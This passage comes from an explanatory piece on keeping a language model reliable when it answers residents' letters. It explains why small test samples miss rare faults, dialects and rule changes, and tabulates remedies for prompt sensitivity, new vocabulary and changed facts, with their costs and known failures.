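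Rare problems are even easier to miss. A fault that affects one letter in 1,000 would harm ten residents a month, but the test of 200 letters has an 82% chance of missing it. If 3% of residents write in a particular dialect, the sample would contain only about six of their letters, so the office would have to seek out more. The test also can't cover a rule that changes next month. Every phrasing of the prompt may then give the same outdated answer, and a system that looks only for disagreements would let it through.

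### The remedies compared

Most of the methods researchers have tested deal with the form of the prompt. Dialect, new words and changed facts require different remedies, which the table includes for comparison.

| Remedy | Shift addressed | Access needed | Cost | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch calibration | Prompt form, where it favours one label | Probabilities and a batch of inputs | Almost none | Uneven mix of right answers |
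| Averaging over templates | Prompt form | Probabilities | One call per template | One bad template |
| Majority voting | Prompt form | Text of the answers | One call per vote | Errors that most phrasings share; many possible answers |
| Training on many phrasings | Prompt form | Weights and labelled examples | One training run | Large gap between best and worst phrasings remains |
| Merging conflicting updates | Prompt form | Weights and labelled examples | One training run with extra memory | No advantage in the LoRA-trained models |
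| Flip-Flop Consistency | Prompt form | Weights and unlabelled examples | One training run | Reinforces a wrong majority |
| Training on dialect | Dialect | Weights and suitable text | Collecting text, then training | Better recognition may not mean better answers |
| Definitions in the prompt | New words and meanings | Prompt only | Keeping a glossary | Terms nobody has listed |
| Retrieval | Changed facts | Prompt and current documents | Searches, longer prompts and upkeep | Old pages, or a model that ignores the right page |
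| Fixing the version | None; it prevents changes in the model | A dated version from the supplier | None until the version retires | Knowledge ages, and the supplier ends the version |
| Rerunning tests | Any shift that the test cases contain | Text of the answers | Labelling and repeated calls | Rare cases and outdated test letters |
| Monitoring inputs | Changes in writers, topics or vocabulary | The office's own records | Staff time | Changes that nobody records |
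| Sending disagreements to a person | Prompt form and ambiguous letters | Text of the answers | At least two calls, plus a clerk | Wrong answers on which all runs agree |
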